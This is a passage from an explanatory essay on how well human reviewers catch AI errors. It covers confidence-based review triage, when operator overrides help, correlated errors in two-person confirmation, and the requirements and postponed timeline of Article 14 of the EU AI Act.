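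This is also better than checking everything for two minutes, which caught three errors in the example. But if the model's doubt doesn't predict its errors, the doubtful third contains only a third of them, and the reviewers again catch 1.8. They catch more than three only if the doubtful third contains more than about 56% of the errors.

Jain and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's low confidence can help identify its errors. Their checking model judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable answers that gave the most common verdict. The 15% of the 1,918 sentences with the lowest confidence contained about 47% of its errors. If the outputs in the queue followed the same pattern, fully checking the 18 with the lowest confidence would catch about 2.5 errors and take 108 of the reviewers' 240 minutes.

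Concentrating errors also makes each check more productive. If 40 outputs contain 80% of the six errors, 12% of those outputs are wrong instead of 5%. For the operator in the first section's example, 45% of flags would then be justified instead of 24%. Encountering errors more often might also help the operator notice them.

The weakness of this method is that confident errors never reach a reviewer. An organisation can limit the damage by also checking a random sample of the other outputs, which would show whether the model's doubt still predicts its errors. It should also consider how much harm an error would do:

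> value of a check per minute = chance the output is wrong × hit rate × harm avoided ÷ minutes needed

By this measure, when two checks take equally long and are equally effective, an output with a 3% chance of error deserves a check before one with a 30% chance if an error in the first would do more than ten times as much harm. A target for a missile strike might deserve a full check even when the model's confidence is high.

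### When an override helps

Flagging an error does some good only if what the operator does next is better than accepting the output. In the first section's example, the operator flags 125 outputs, of which 30 are wrong and 95 are right. The AI is therefore right on 76% of the outputs that the operator doubts. If the operator replaces all of these with their own answers, the change is:

> change in correct outputs = flagged outputs × (share of replacements that are right − share of flagged AI outputs that are right)

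The operator's replacements must be right more than 76% of the time to improve accuracy. If 90% were right, there would be about 17 more correct outputs, and if 60% were right, there would be 20 fewer. The result depends on the operator's accuracy on flagged outputs, which are likely to be harder than average.

If the operator reversed the AI's answer to every flagged yes-or-no question, 30 wrong answers would become right and 95 right answers would become wrong, so the reversal would be correct only 24% of the time. This would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. Usually, the operator should treat a flag as a reason to look for more evidence, as a doctor does by calling a radiologist.

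Laboratory studies can make overriding look safer than it is. If half of the AI's outputs are wrong, the same operator's replacements need to be right only 14% of the time.

In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 most doubtful sentences, while the majority verdict of several people was right on 71.3%. Using the people's verdicts for these sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. On the other sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%, so using people's verdicts there would have lowered accuracy.

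A doctor should defer to advice when its source is more likely than she is to be right about that kind of case, judging by their records. If she doesn't know the source's record, she should seek more evidence. The same test applies to advice from models and colleagues, which matters if Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right that wrong advice from either does similar harm.

### What Article 14 requires

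Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions to this rule for policing, migration and border control. It does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

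These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law amending the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For high-risk systems built into products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028 (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The delay was partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards and guidelines they need to comply.

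The evidence supports parts of Article 14. People catch more errors when a system gives them sources they can check, and learning about a system's errors seems to make them check more. But knowing about automation bias by itself gives weak protection. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial had trained in evaluating AI output critically, yet those who received altered recommendations scored lower.

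The rule requiring two people to confirm a match helps most if they make different mistakes. If each misses 40% of false matches independently, 16% get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.25, 22% get past both, by the same formula as for two models. If they rely on the same resemblance, as the detectives and prosecutors did in the case of Angela Lipps, the second person may catch almost none of the false matches the first missed. The rule also delays correct matches. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of them independently, 19% fail to get both confirmations.

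Good design cannot make up for too little time. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recommend tools that slow operators down and prompt them to reflect, or that show them reasons for doubt. But they also argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload should not count as automation bias. In their view, if Lavender's operators had no reasonable time to verify its output, the resulting deaths came from misuse of the system. Operators in that position could be unable to check the output even if they understood automation bias well.

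Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a system could meet its design requirements while its operators miss most errors. In the experiments described here, people often missed a third or more of wrong outputs, even when evidence was available. These results can support human oversight only as an additional safeguard, and only if the organisation has measured what share of deliberately inserted errors its own operators catch at their normal working pace. Until it has done so, it is safest to assume that operators will miss every wrong output.
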